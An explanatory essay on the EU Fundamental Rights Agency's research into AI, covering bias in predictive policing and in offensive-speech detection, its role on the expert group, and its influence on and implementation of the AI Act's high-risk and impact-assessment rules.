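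- FRA's *Facial recognition technology* (2019) came out in November and concentrated on live systems, which compare faces on video cameras with images in a database. Few police forces in the EU used them yet, but several were testing them.

The agency's first large study of AI was *Getting the future right* (2020), for which it interviewed 91 officials and company staff in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain, as well as 10 experts. All the officials and staff knew that AI raised data protection issues, but the checks they made before using a system were mostly technical and rarely covered other rights.

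### Goodey and the expert group

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, partly to write ethics guidelines. *Joanna Goodey*, the OECD's 2022 speaker biography, calls Goodey a member of the group, whereas FRA says the agency itself was assigned to it.

Both descriptions are probably right. The European Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members* let public bodies that joined the group nominate their own representatives. The AI HLEG's December 2018 *Draft ethics guidelines* list Joanna Goodey with "Fundamental Rights Agency" beneath her name. FRA therefore seems to have held the seat, with Goodey as its representative. It was the only EU agency on a list of 52 experts that included people from Google, IBM, Airbus, the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights group Access Now.

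The group's draft derived its ethical principles from fundamental rights. It also included questions for developers, such as whether they kept testing for bias once a system was in use, and whether people knew where to complain about discrimination. The group planned to adapt these questions to four uses of AI, one of which was profiling and law enforcement.

It is unclear how much Goodey influenced this. In its call, published before it chose the members, the Commission had told the group to consider the EU Charter and build on FRA's work. The group worked by consensus where it could, and its members had a duty of professional secrecy, so the published draft does not show who argued for what.

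In its 2019 annual report, which Pollicino and Monti quote, FRA also said that ethics could complement an approach based on rights "but should not replace it". Rights are legal obligations, unlike an ethical code that a company sets for itself and can abandon.

Goodey does not appear to have published an article on AI under her own name. The OECD listed her as a speaker at its February 2022 conference on AI and work, and its *Full conference programme* (2022) offered replays of the sessions. Her biography for the event says that her work "encompasses the field of AI" but includes none of her opinions.

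The research is easier to connect with Reichel, who managed the AI projects, than with Goodey. He joined FRA in 2014 from the International Centre for Migration Policy Development, and according to *David Reichel* he has also taught quantitative methods at Vienna University. CPDP's conference page *From principles to practice* credits him with coordinating and co-authoring several FRA reports. As Head of Research, Goodey presumably helped decide which projects went ahead, but the reports do not record her decisions.

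### How predictions can distort the data

In *Bias in algorithms*, published in December 2022, FRA moved from interviewing people about AI to running experiments. A week earlier, Michael O'Flaherty, then the agency's director, had called for constant testing and close human supervision of AI in *Video blog by Michael O'Flaherty* (2022).

One experiment concerned predictive policing, in which software estimates where crime is likely so that the police can decide where to patrol. The software learns from recorded crime. Officers find more crime in the places they patrol, and their new records go back into the software. This feedback loop can make an early error persist or grow.

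FRA simulated the process on a computer, which allowed it to set the true level of crime and see whether the predictions stayed close to that level. The program predicted crime, sent out patrols, added what they found to the data and repeated the cycle. The predictions could drift away from the true level of crime and keep sending the police to the same neighbourhoods. Differences in how often victims reported crime, or in how easily the police detected it, could start the drift. Software that reacted too strongly to small differences in the data made the drift worse.

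Suppose, with invented numbers, that districts A and B have 100 offences each. Victims report 50 in A and 30 in B, so A has 62.5% of recorded crime even though the two districts are equally affected. Patrols then find 40 unreported offences. If the police divide the patrols according to recorded crime, they find 25 of these in A and 15 in B. A's share stays at 62.5%, so the extra police work neither increases the error nor corrects it. If the police send every patrol to A, all 40 new records come from there and its share rises to 75%, which gives the software three times as many recorded offences in A as in B.

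A simulation can show that such a loop is possible and what makes it more likely, but not how often one occurs in real police forces. Victims also continue to report crimes in places with few patrols, which should slow the loop. But this would not remove the original error, since victims in B would still be reporting less.

In its other experiment, FRA tested software that detects offensive speech. It built models in English, German and Italian and found that words such as "Muslim" or "gay" often made them rate a harmless sentence as more offensive. A platform relying on such a model could delete posts by the people it meant to protect.

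FRA concluded that the EU should require regular assessments of high-risk algorithms, before and after anyone starts using them. The EU was already negotiating a law that could impose this requirement.

### High-risk AI and the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU gave it final approval in May 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, including some kinds of biometric identification and social scoring, though with exceptions. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment, education, policing and asylum. For chatbots and deepfakes, it mainly requires transparency, and it has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

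For high-risk systems, most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, but some fall on the deployer, which uses it. One of the deployer's duties is the fundamental rights impact assessment, as Kolman (2025) set out in a presentation on FRA's work. Under Article 27, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, whom this could affect, what harm they could suffer, and what will be done if that harm occurs. The duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. It also covers the use of AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

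FRA examined how ready organisations were for this in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, published on 4 December 2025. The agency held interviews and focus groups in five member states in 2024, covering asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The AI systems it studied included software that screens job applications, assesses children's reading and helps officials decide on benefits.

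The main finding was a gap between what the law requires and what organisations do. They assessed risks to rights in ways that varied by country and sector, and many lacked the expertise or a method to do so. Timing explains some of this. In *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, a presentation of the report, Van der Have (2025) notes that the interviews coincided with the Act's adoption and that people were uncertain about it. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, so the results are better read as a starting point than as a sign that the law has failed.

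The report also raised problems that more experience may not solve, such as the definition of AI. FRA wants the authorities to interpret it broadly, since even a fairly simple program can do harm when it helps decide who receives a benefit.

Another is an exception in Article 6, which exempts a provider from the strict duties for a system in a high-risk area if the provider concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. FRA worries that reading such exceptions broadly would leave out systems that matter. Software that sorts asylum files might count as preparation, yet it could determine which evidence an official reads first.

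FRA also considers self-assessment insufficient without independent oversight, because providers have an interest in finding their own systems safe. It wants oversight bodies to have enough money and expertise in fundamental rights, and it asked for more investment in testing for bias because organisations cannot reduce a risk they do not know how to measure.

### Did FRA influence the Act?

Pollicino and Monti argue that FRA shaped the Act indirectly but substantially. They find that the Act matches the agency's advice in five respects: its basis in fundamental rights, limits on biometric identification, grading of systems by risk, impact assessments and requirement for human oversight. These matches suggest influence, but many others wanted similar things. The expert group, for instance, was already calling for human oversight in 2018, although FRA had a seat on it too.

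The preparatory documents are better evidence, and they show that FRA was part of the discussion while officials were preparing the law. The Commission's impact assessment for the 2021 proposal cited *Getting the future right* and named FRA among those who had suggested stronger checks on risks to rights. The European Parliament's research service also referred to the agency's work.

Pollicino and Monti see the duty to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments as one of the clearest signs of FRA's influence. In 2020, FRA recommended that the EU consider making such assessments mandatory before anyone used any AI system, in both the public and private sectors, and that they cover every right in the Charter. FRA probably helped to spread the idea, but the Commission left this duty for deployers out of its 2021 proposal, even though it had read the report. Parliament added the duty in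 2023, and the final version is narrower than FRA had recommended, since it exempts most private companies.

On impact assessments, Pollicino and Monti also cite the December 2025 report alongside the earlier ones, but it appeared more than a year after the Act became law and so cannot have influenced it.

They acknowledge that speakers in Parliament's plenary debates on the Act hardly mentioned FRA, and suggest that agencies like FRA do their work earlier and less visibly. That is plausible, and short political speeches are a poor place to look for citations. But if the lack of references isn't evidence against FRA's influence, it is hard to say what would be.

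The text of the Act does cite FRA, although Pollicino and Monti say it does not. Article 67(5) makes the agency a permanent member of the advisory forum, which gives expert advice to the Commission and to the board of national representatives that coordinates the Act's application. The EU's cybersecurity agency and three European standards bodies also have permanent seats. The provision is weak evidence of who influenced the rest of the Act, but it gives FRA a formal role in how the EU applies the law.

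### Putting the Act into practice in 2026

FRA's role has become more practical since the Act passed. It was helping the European AI Office, the Commission department that oversees much of the Act, to develop a template for fundamental rights impact assessments when it published its December 2025 report. In Venice in April 2026, FRA's director said that governing AI could succeed only with coordinated cooperation across borders.

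In 2026 the agency also reached an agreement with European standards bodies. A provider that follows officially recognised technical standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act, so the engineers who write those standards may decide in practice how much testing for bias is enough. The advisory forum, where FRA sits alongside these bodies, held its first meeting on 19 June 2026.

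Meanwhile, in November 2025, the Commission had proposed simplifying the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal would postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026, because the standards that companies needed were late. It would also stop requiring providers that used the Article 6 exception to register their systems in a public database, which would make it harder for outsiders to see who was relying on the exception.

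FRA said in its December 2025 report, which Pollicino and Monti quote, that it was still "early days" for the Act and that practical guidance might be a better way to simplify it. It said that any changes should be based on evidence and must not reduce the existing protection of rights. Guidance would help organisations that do not know how to assess a risk to rights, which was the problem FRA had found in its interviews. It would be less help to a company waiting for a technical standard, but postponing the duties also delays protection for the people these systems affect.
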